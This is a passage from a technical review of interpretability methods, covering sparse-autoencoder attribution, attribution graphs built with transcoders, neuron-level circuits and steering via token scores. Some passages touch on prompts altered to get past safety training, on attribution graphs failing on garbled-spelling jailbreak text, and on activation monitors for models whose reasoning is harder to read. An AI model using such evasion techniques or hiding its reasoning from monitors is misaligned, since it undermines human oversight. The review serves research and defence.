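| Through feature 2 | $1 \times (-1) = -1$ | $1 \times 1 = 1$ |
| Total score | 2 | 1 |

Substituting the features into the output gives $y = 2x_1 + x_2$, so the totals are the ordinary gradients for the two tokens. This happens whenever the feature scores are gradients and the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. Only the separate rows show that token 1 raises the output through one feature and lowers it through the other. The framework sums over the features, so its word scores no longer show which concept a word activated.

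The formula can also give a token's score the wrong sign with other feature scores. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, gradient × activation gives $\psi_1 = 3$ and $\psi_2 = 4$. Token 1 then scores $3 - 4 = -1$, although increasing $x_1$ still raises the output.

The paper's appendix gives a different calculation, which multiplies the feature scores by the SAE's decoder directions instead of the derivatives that describe what activates each feature. In the example, rebuilding $x_1$ and $x_2$ requires the decoder directions $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The original scores of 3 and 1 then become $3(1,1) + 1(0,1) = (3,4)$, which wrongly ranks token 2 above token 1. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute some of their results to "decompression" by the decoder, which suggests that the experiments used the appendix's calculation.

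### What the SAE adds

The paper judges explanations by three numbers. Sparseness runs from 0, when all tokens have equal scores, to 1, when a single token has all the credit. The other two come from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Relative input stability (RIS) compares the explanation $\phi(x)$ with the explanations of slightly altered inputs $x'$ that the model puts in the same class:

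$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\,/\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert\,/\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

If a 1% change to the input changes the explanation by at most 5%, RIS is 5. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in the model's output instead. Lower values mean more stable explanations. These are the results on ADNI, with patients before the slash and controls after it:

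| Version | Sparseness | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.33 / 0.25 | 5.61 / 5.62 | 16.93 / 16.93 |
| The same, with SAE | 0.20 / 0.17 | 5.63 / 5.62 | 16.93 / 16.93 |
| Optimiser | 0.42 / 0.42 | 5.05 / 5.07 | 16.35 / 16.38 |
| Optimiser with SAE | 0.27 / 0.27 | 1.62 / 1.00 | 12.93 / 12.30 |

Adding the SAE to gradient × activation leaves stability almost unchanged and makes the scores less sparse. The transformer optimiser alone improves RIS by about a tenth, and the large improvement appears only when it is combined with the SAE. The SAE doesn't help the diffusion optimiser, whose RIS for patients is 9.28 with and without it. For raw activations, the SAE worsens RIS from 14.3 to 21.3 for patients. For layer conductance, it improves RIS from 12.4 to 5.6 for patients but hardly changes it for controls.

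The significance tests make the SAE's benefit look more general than this. Mamalakis and colleagues report "robust stability gains" with p-values as low as $10^{-95}$, but their appendix shows that the smallest p-values are for drops in sparseness, which are losses by the paper's own standard. The optimiser's sparseness, for example, fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The test of RIS used the diffusion optimiser, where the SAE lowered RIS only from 9.31 to 9.18 for controls.

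To test whether the explanations carry over to new patients, Mamalakis and colleagues applied everything they had trained on ADNI to BrainLAT, a Latin American dataset, without further training. Its patients have Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, so both the population and the diagnoses differ from ADNI's. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing between two classes. Yet the optimiser with the SAE had an RIS of 0.68 for patients and 0.47 for controls, lower than on ADNI. When the classifier distinguished three groups, its accuracy was 40% and the optimiser lost most of its stability advantage, with an RIS between 4.9 and 5.8, compared with 6.0 to 6.1 for gradient × activation with the SAE. The paper gives no BrainLAT results without the SAE, so we can't tell from this test how much the SAE contributed.

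One of the transfer results is probably a copying error. It comes from another version of the optimiser, which adds a constraint that pushes a two-dimensional map of the scores, made with UMAP, towards a straight line. For patients, this version's sparseness, RIS and ROS on BrainLAT match the ADNI values to at least six digits. The standard deviations differ by a factor of about 1.155 in all three cases, the ratio that two common formulas would give on the same four numbers.

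### Stable explanations can be wrong

An optimiser that gave every patient the same word scores would have an RIS and ROS of zero, the best possible values, but would explain nothing about any individual prediction. The published results don't rule out that the trained optimiser partly behaves this way. On ADNI, the standard deviation of its sparseness is at most 0.001, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for gradient × activation without the SAE. This doesn't prove the explanations are nearly constant, because different explanations can have the same sparseness, but comparing the optimiser with a constant explanation would have been an easy check.

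A faithful explanation can also be unstable. In the earlier toy model, integrated gradients give "dreadful" and "awful" a score of 2 each. After "dreadful" is removed, "awful" correctly gets all 4. The explanation changes a lot but the output stays the same, so ROS divides by zero and becomes infinite, the worst possible score. One definition quoted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring stability only under small changes to unimportant features. RIS and ROS require only that the predicted class stay the same.

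In the ADNI results, feature ablation has the worst RIS of the six basic methods, at about 23, even though it's the only one that measures the effect of removing part of the representation. Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × activation all have an ROS between 16.93 and 16.95, with or without the SAE, although their sparseness ranges from 0.06 to 0.43. ROS apparently doesn't distinguish between explanations that distribute attribution very differently.

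The printed training objective adds to the uncertainty. The optimiser minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\mathrm{RIS}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\mathrm{ROS}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{Sparseness} + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{Distance}$$

where the last term measures the distance from the average explanation. Lowering RIS from 5 to 1 raises the first term from $0.2\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1$. The objective therefore rewards unstable explanations with evenly spread scores, while the results table treats low RIS, low ROS and high sparseness as best. The code may use the opposite signs, or the improvement in stability may come from another part of the training. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

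Mamalakis and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 files with the top half of the tokens highlighted and asked which file came from patients. They did not delete the highlighted words to see whether the classifier's prediction changed, in either the main experiments or the appendix. In both two-class tests, GPT-5.1 answered correctly for every version of the optimiser, including the one without the SAE, but that version failed in the three-class test. The files also contained each patient's full text, so GPT-5.1 could have recognised the patients from their test results without using the highlights. The experiment measures plausibility at most. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the highlights without the SAE as clinically uninformative in the two-class tests, but according to GPT-5.1's printed answer for ADNI, they draw attention to "the worst-performing cognitive segments".

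The lack of a deletion test matters because Mamalakis and colleagues suggest using the explanations to choose which cognitive tests patients should take. For the patient group, the optimiser with the SAE gives a reading test called ANART a relative contribution of 0.00, but adding the UMAP constraint raises it to 0.50, the highest of all nine groups of questions and tests. The framework was meant to remove this kind of disagreement between methods. Removing the ANART result from the records and rerunning the classifier would show whether the model relies on it. Showing that doctors could safely skip the test would also require clinical evidence, especially since the classifier gets more than a quarter of its cases wrong.

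Other researchers have built fidelity into the training of an explainer. *DeepFaith* (2025) generates many explanations for each input, removes near-duplicates, filters the rest with ten fidelity metrics and trains a transformer to imitate those that pass. The result still depends on how good the metrics are. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cautions that learned explainers may be unfaithful on inputs unlike their training data, as those in BrainLAT are.

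Another kind of stability does involve the model's behaviour. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) starts from the highlighted features alone, adds up to $r$ others and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one of its examples, two methods highlight largely the same parts of an input but have very different stability rates. A method that gave every input the same explanation would not automatically score well on this test.

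### Attention combined with concept vectors

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, keep the concept in the explanation by choosing it in advance. They train a probe for a concept such as stripes and call its direction $v$ a concept activation vector. For a class with logit $g$, the score of token $i$ is

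$$S_i = \bar A_i\,\big(\nabla_{h_i} g\cdot v\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's representation at the chosen layer, and $\bar A_i$ is the average attention the token receives from the classification token, a special token whose final representation determines the prediction. The bracketed term measures how much the logit would rise if $h_i$ moved towards the concept.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and concept sensitivities of 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying each weight by its sensitivity gives scores of 0.10 and −0.08, so the average is slightly positive. Without attention, the average sensitivity would be −0.3. Weighting by attention can therefore change the overall result for a class, which Eggen and colleagues report as the share of inputs whose average is positive. The gradient already includes effects that reach the output through later attention layers, so it isn't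 obvious that multiplying by attention again makes the score more faithful.

Eggen and colleagues tested the concept scores only on an image model, where the tokens are patches of a picture. For four classes, including zebras and fire engines, the concept they expected to matter usually dominated in the deeper layers. The maps for individual images were less consistent. At the same layer, the spots in one picture of a dalmatian had positive scores, but some of the spots in another had negative scores. They used no fidelity metric for these maps and didn't compare them with maps that leave out attention. Using the method on text would require sets of example texts for each concept.

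They ran deletion tests on a separate method that scores words for BERT without using concepts. This method multiplies the classification token's attention to each word by the positive part of the gradient for that attention weight, then averages over heads and layers. The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better. SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking parts of the input.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDb (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
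|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

Adding gradients clearly improves on attention alone. The combined score does about as well as SHAP on SST-2, better on IMDb and slightly worse on AG News. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. When only the top words remain, SHAP does better on IMDb (a loss of 0.179 against 0.208), and the two are nearly equal on the other datasets. The same masking test could be applied to the concept maps by checking whether hiding the patches with the highest "stripes" scores lowers the zebra logit more than hiding random patches.

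## Graphs that link prompt, internal features and output

The concept scores of Eggen and colleagues track one concept that the researcher chose in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic published a more ambitious method, intended to trace the whole route from the prompt through the model's features to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph of this route, which links the words of the prompt to the output token through the active features, with a number on every arrow. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

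### A substitute for the feed-forward blocks

An SAE describes the activations at one layer. A feature's effect on features in later layers has to pass through feed-forward blocks, where the result depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting a block's output from its input as a sum of a few features.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that block and every later one. If $x^l$ is the vector entering the block at layer $l$, then

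$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}\, a^{l'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^l$ and the block's real output, plus a penalty on active features.

Cross-layer transcoders, which write to many layers at once, make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The longer one showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does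 this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out that process.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features reduced the error to 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of the research model with this transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy predictions, where the model was at least 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. But a substitute that often predicts a different token can't explain the original model's prediction, so the next step corrects the substitute's errors.

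### Freezing everything else

For a given prompt, the researchers run the original model and record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at each layer and position. They add these differences back as constants and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that prompt. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model.

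With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct connections between the two, including those that pass through the frozen attention. The arrows into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold. An arrow can start from a token vector, a feature or an error node, which stands for one of the added differences. No arrows lead into an error node, because the transcoder can't explain what produced it.

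The earlier toy model with "dreadful" and "awful" shows what this adds to a token score. Its output is 4 if at least one of the words is present. A transcoder could reproduce it with two features that both receive $a + b$. The first, $f_1$, is active whenever the sum is above 0, and the second, $f_2$, only when it is above 1:

$$y = 4f_1 - 2f_2$$

With both words present, each feature has the value 2, so the graph shows an arrow of +8 from $f_1$ to the output and one of −4 from $f_2$. Removing "awful" halves $f_1$ and switches $f_2$ off, and these changes cancel, so $y$ stays at 4. A reader who knows the thresholds can work this out from the graph. The graph of the other model, $y = 2a + 2b$, has an arrow of 2 from each word straight to the output, although integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the two models identical scores.

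### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Good token scores would presumably highlight "Dallas" and "capital". But they wouldn't distinguish a model that has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from one that first works out that Dallas is in Texas.

A list of active features that includes some for Texas shows that the model represents the state, but not that it uses this information to find the answer. An accurate probe has the same limitation.

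The graph links token-level and representation-level evidence. One path runs from "Dallas" to the Texas features and on to features that promote "Austin". A second runs from "capital" through features that promote naming a capital. A third runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing the Texas features, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

To test the two-step path, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence for the path than the graph alone, because the prompt still said "Dallas", so the model must have used the represented state to choose the capital.

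### How much of the answer the graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues summarise a graph with two scores, which are easiest to follow on a simplified version of the Dallas example. In this table, with made-up numbers, each row shows where a node's input comes from:

| Node | "Dallas" | "capital" | Texas feature | Capital-naming feature | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.8 | 0 | – | – | 0.2 |
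| Capital-naming feature | 0 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Output "Austin" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The method multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products, as CAGE does for sentences. "Dallas" gets $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$ and "capital" gets $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. The remaining 0.23 comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share that reaches the output from the prompt rather than from error nodes, here 0.77. The completeness score gives partial credit because it measures how much of each important node's direct input is explained, taking each node separately.

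On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. The difference makes sense because the explained fractions multiply along a path. If each step explains 90% of its input, seven steps explain only 48%.

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the method keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. For a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, and the strictest left 27 nodes with a completeness of 0.58. For the diagrams in the papers, the researchers simplify the graphs further by grouping similar features by hand and leaving out parts they consider uninteresting, but Ameisen and colleagues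 don't score these final diagrams.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and their published case studies come from the successes. For someone who needs to explain one particular output, the method's failure on the other three quarters of prompts matters more than the quality of the best graphs.

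### Testing the arrows

Neither score measures whether the original model works the way the graph suggests. The added differences guarantee that the substitute gives the same output as the original model on the unaltered prompt, but it could still compute that output in a different way. The researchers therefore change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

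The most detailed example is the graph for Haiku's answer to "36+59=", which shows several paths working in parallel. One path handles the last digits, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes sums ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths give 95.

The intermediate features are necessary because of how a feature adds up its inputs. Suppose that a single feature could detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input for $x + y$ would be a contribution $p(x)$ from the first number plus a contribution $q(y)$ from the second, so

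$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive. With a threshold of zero, the feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but did not predict the exact answers.

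These tests are fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, reversed their activity instead of just removing it, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also froze the attention weights during the tests, which excluded any effect through attention from both the result and the prediction.

Broader checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected substitute. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Errors accumulated over many layers, and the size of the responses became especially unreliable. Larger transcoders reconstruct the activations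 better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful account of the mechanism.

The arrows may also help researchers choose features for steering, since a feature's activity alone is often a misleading guide. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering along it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

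### When the important step is in the attention

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved, which in some cases was the main question. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the second "Sally" came from the first. It leaves out the mechanism, which is that attention went to the first "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

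The graph for a multiple-choice question was just as unhelpful. The model was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and it chose option B. The graph traced the "B" in the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features by hand that were active on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

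The gap can be closed in principle. If researchers write the query and the key behind an attention score as sums of contributions from features, $q = \sum_i q_i$ and $k = \sum_j k_j$, the score is also a sum:

$$q\cdot k = \sum_i\sum_j q_i\cdot k_j$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention between two positions. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The terms are difficult to analyze because there are so many. With 100 features at each position, every attention head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions, and several heads may contribute to the same result.

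Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returns to multiple-choice questions and studies how signs of harm in a question affect the answer. It traces how features on the query and key sides change where heads attend, which the original graphs left out. These, too, are preliminary results on one type of question.

### Missing causes and misleading names

Error nodes can hide an explanation completely. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and reconstructed the garbled words badly. Attempts to get around a model's safety training often use unusual text, so the method may fail on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

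The graph also shows only active features, but an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names that suppress those declining features. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher needs to know what switched the declining features off, but the graph doesn't show them.

The toy model has the same problem. If only "dreadful" is present, $f_2$ is inactive, and the graph shows one path worth 4. Adding "awful" activates $f_2$ and leaves the output at 4, although a reader of the graph would expect 8. Ameisen and colleagues found the hidden features in Haiku by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. This works when a researcher already suspects what to vary.

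Each graph describes a single prompt. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they could in theory give a general map of the model, but many strongly connected features are never active together, so their connection has no effect on real text. Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. This produced lists of connections that made more sense, but the measure sometimes turned tiny weights into important ones. It also misses suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it. A general map worked best for addition, where they could restrict it to features active on two-digit sums.

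The addition examples also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. Working only from ordinary example texts, the researchers mistook a feature that represented "6 plus 9" for one that represented a sum ending in 5. Such mistakes are easy to catch in addition, because a person can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No complete plot is possible for a vague concept such as refusal. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Twelve different prompts all led Haiku to write "during", but no single feature was active on all of them, so a group labelled "say during" may contain different features on each prompt.

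Software has made the method easier to use. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that builds these graphs for other models and is connected to the feature database Neuronpedia. ELIA, a 2026 web application for non-specialists, combines token attribution with circuit tracing and uses an AI model to describe the resulting diagrams in plain language. These descriptions make a graph easier to understand, but they can introduce errors. Non-experts have difficulty noticing such errors, or cases where the graph itself misrepresents the model.

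### Reading neurons directly

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and never reconstruct the model perfectly. Using the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its feed-forward blocks, would avoid both problems. Most researchers had given up on neurons and turned to SAEs because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

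The comparison in *Circuit Tracing* supported that view. Both types of transcoder did much better than neurons on every measure of interpretability and graph quality. However, Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activity to zero to make the neurons easier to interpret, and the discarded activity counted as error. Keeping all the neuron activity would reproduce the model exactly, but the graph would be larger.

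Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron graphs don't have to be large. They report that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and they use gradients to find the neurons that matter for an output. They also revisited the task of naming a state's capital from one of its cities, and found that small groups of neurons handled steps such as getting from the city to the state. Steering those neurons changed the answer. The Dallas result therefore doesn't seem to depend on transcoders.

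In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata makes the broader claim that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the model with later improvements to the design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

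In Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, had one main role. Another 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with one concept and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

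In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata also says that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one role. Weak activity matters for attribution graphs because many weak activations can add up to a large effect. If they are harder to interpret than the strong ones, a graph of neurons may have no error nodes and still have parts that nobody can explain.

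A clear label doesn't establish how a neuron affects the output, just as it doesn't for an SAE feature. Interpreting neurons also doesn't solve the problem of frozen attention, because neurons are in the feed-forward blocks.

### Two teams change their priorities

While this debate continued, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team wants to choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and to measure progress by results on concrete tasks. Earlier that year, it had reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. On a task like that, a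 detailed decomposition is worth the extra effort only if it beats the simpler method.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, an approach that includes circuit tracing. It now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research that describes models at other levels of detail.

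Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may no longer reveal problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that check activations directly. It also needs to learn why its models misbehaved in real incidents.

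Neither monitoring nor investigation requires a complete graph. A monitor has to detect a particular kind of thought reliably and with little work per output across millions of outputs, so it can't depend on hours of manual analysis for each prompt. An investigator has to find what caused one decision, and a partial graph can be enough if it leads to an intervention that changes the outcome, as happened with the Texas features.

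## From influential words to a change in behaviour

Token scores can also guide an intervention. The simplest is to find the words that led to an unwanted response and delete them from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues roughly halved the toxicity of the output this way, by blanking out trigger words. Researchers can instead leave the prompt unchanged and use the scores to build a steering vector. In both cases, the scores are only worth computing if the result is better than that of a change made without them, such as deleting a random word or instructing the model to avoid the unwanted response.

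### Scoring words by the meaning of the response

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) steers a model's responses by editing the prompt. Its method, ConceptX, scores only content words such as nouns and verbs, which the paper calls concepts, and ignores words like "the" and "of".

Most token scores measure how likely the model is to repeat its exact response. But a model can say the same thing in other words, so ConceptX compares meanings instead. It creates many versions of the prompt, each with only some of the concepts, and lets the model respond to each version. For a set of concepts $S$ and the model's response $f(S)$, it computes

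$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(f(S)),\ E(t)\big)$$

where $E$ is an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The target $t$ can be the model's original response, a reference text, or a single aspect of the response, such as "harmful". A concept's score is the average of $v$ over the versions that contain it, minus the average over those that don't.

ConceptX can delete the missing concepts or replace them with antonyms or with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini. Replacement keeps the prompt grammatical.

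For example, take the prompt "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO" and the aspect "woman". Suppose that ConceptX replaces one of three concepts at a time, and the responses have these made-up similarities to "woman":

| Concept replaced | Similarity | Score of that concept |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.10 | (0.28 + 0.34)/2 − 0.10 = 0.21 |
| "ideal" | 0.28 | (0.10 + 0.34)/2 − 0.28 = −0.06 |
| "CEO" | 0.34 | (0.10 + 0.28)/2 − 0.34 = −0.15 |

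The response moves furthest from the aspect when "woman" is missing, so "woman" gets the highest score. If the computing budget allows, ConceptX adds random versions with several concepts missing. These matter when words are redundant, like "dreadful" and "awful" in the toy model.

Amara and colleagues tested the method on 240 prompts like this one. On all three models, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of the prompts, while TokenSHAP did so in under 10%. The word came first nearly twice as often when gender was the target aspect as when the original response was the target.

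Both comparisons give ConceptX an advantage. The CEO prompt has eight words but only four content words, so a random ranking of the content words would put "woman" in the top two half the time. The target aspect was also the word the method had to find. Choosing the target this way can help an auditor who already suspects gender bias, but it doesn't show that ConceptX would reveal a bias nobody had thought of.

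### Deleting one word from the prompt

To test whether the scores can be used to change sentiment, Amara and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring word from sentences in film reviews. The table shows the average change in the probability of the original sentiment, with a column for each model whose scores they used.

| Word chosen by | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-3B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
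| Random choice | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.128 | 0.348 |
| ConceptX, original response (deletion) | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| ConceptX, original response (neutral words) | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.172 | 0.259 |
| ConceptX, sentiment as the aspect (neutral words) | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

ConceptX beats TokenSHAP on two of the four models and loses to it on the other two. Amara and colleagues think it loses because it skips words such as "not" and "no", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Targeting the aspect made the results worse on three models. Asking GPT-4o mini for the most important word worked best throughout.

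A separate classifier rated the edited sentences, so these numbers don't measure a change in the behaviour of the four models. This is also why the first and last rows barely differ between columns. The test shows whether a method finds words that carry sentiment, not whether it can change the sentiment of a model's responses.

The harm-reduction test does measure responses. Amara and colleagues used 1,113 short prompts from the safety benchmark Salad-Bench, all of which had been altered to get past a model's safety training. They deleted one word from each prompt, gave the shortened prompt to Mistral-7B and had another model judge whether the response was unsafe.

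| Change to the prompt | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Delete a random word | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Delete the top word from ConceptX, "harmful" as the aspect | 31.5% |
| Delete the top word from TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
| Delete the top word from ConceptX, original response (neutral words) | 28.1% |
| Delete the top word from ConceptX, original response (deletion) | 24.2% |
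| Delete the word GPT-4o mini names | 23.3% |
| Add a reminder to respond responsibly | 22.3% |

The best version of ConceptX nearly halves the rate of unsafe responses, although deleting a random word achieves more than a third of that reduction. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that prompt-based defence remains the best option. Self-Reminder, the method in the last row, also needs far less computation, because ConceptX has to generate many responses before it can choose a word.

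Scoring words against the aspect "harmful", the obvious way to use ConceptX here, did worse than scoring them against the original response, though this partly depends on the embedding model. With a larger one, the rate for the aspect version fell from 31.5% to 26.2%, better than the 28.0% for the original response with neutral words. Deleting words with the original response as the target still did best, at 23.6%.

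The test also doesn't measure whether the responses remained useful. Some prompts are ordinary health questions, such as whether steroids are safe for women. Deleting "steroids" makes a harmful response less likely, but it makes the question impossible to answer. Replacing the top word with an antonym was less effective than deleting it, and Amara and colleagues suggest this is because deletion disrupts the prompt's meaning more. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from making prompts unintelligible.

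### Building a steering vector from token scores

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, leave the prompt unchanged and use token scores to build a steering vector. For each behaviour, their method needs 50 example prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response, such as a true and a false answer. It scores the tokens of each prompt $x$ by their effect on

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{preferred}}\mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{dispreferred}}\mid x)$$

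The scores come from integrated gradients. A positive score means the token pushes the model towards the preferred response, and a negative score means the opposite. GrAInS uses only five points along the path from the baseline to the prompt, so the scores are fairly rough.

The method then masks the three tokens with the highest positive scores, which gives the prompt $x_{\setminus +}$, and separately the three with the most negative scores, which gives $x_{\setminus -}$. At each layer $l$, it records how the representation of the last token changes:

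$$\delta_l^+ = h_l(x) - h_l(x_{\setminus +}), \qquad \delta_l^- = h_l(x) - h_l(x_{\setminus -})$$

With 50 prompts, there are 50 vectors of each type per layer. GrAInS summarises each set by its first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. It subtracts one component from the other to get the steering vector:

$$v_l = v_l^+ - v_l^-$$

While the model runs, GrAInS adds this vector and rescales the result to its original length:

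$$h' = (h+\lambda v_l)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\lambda v_l\rVert}$$

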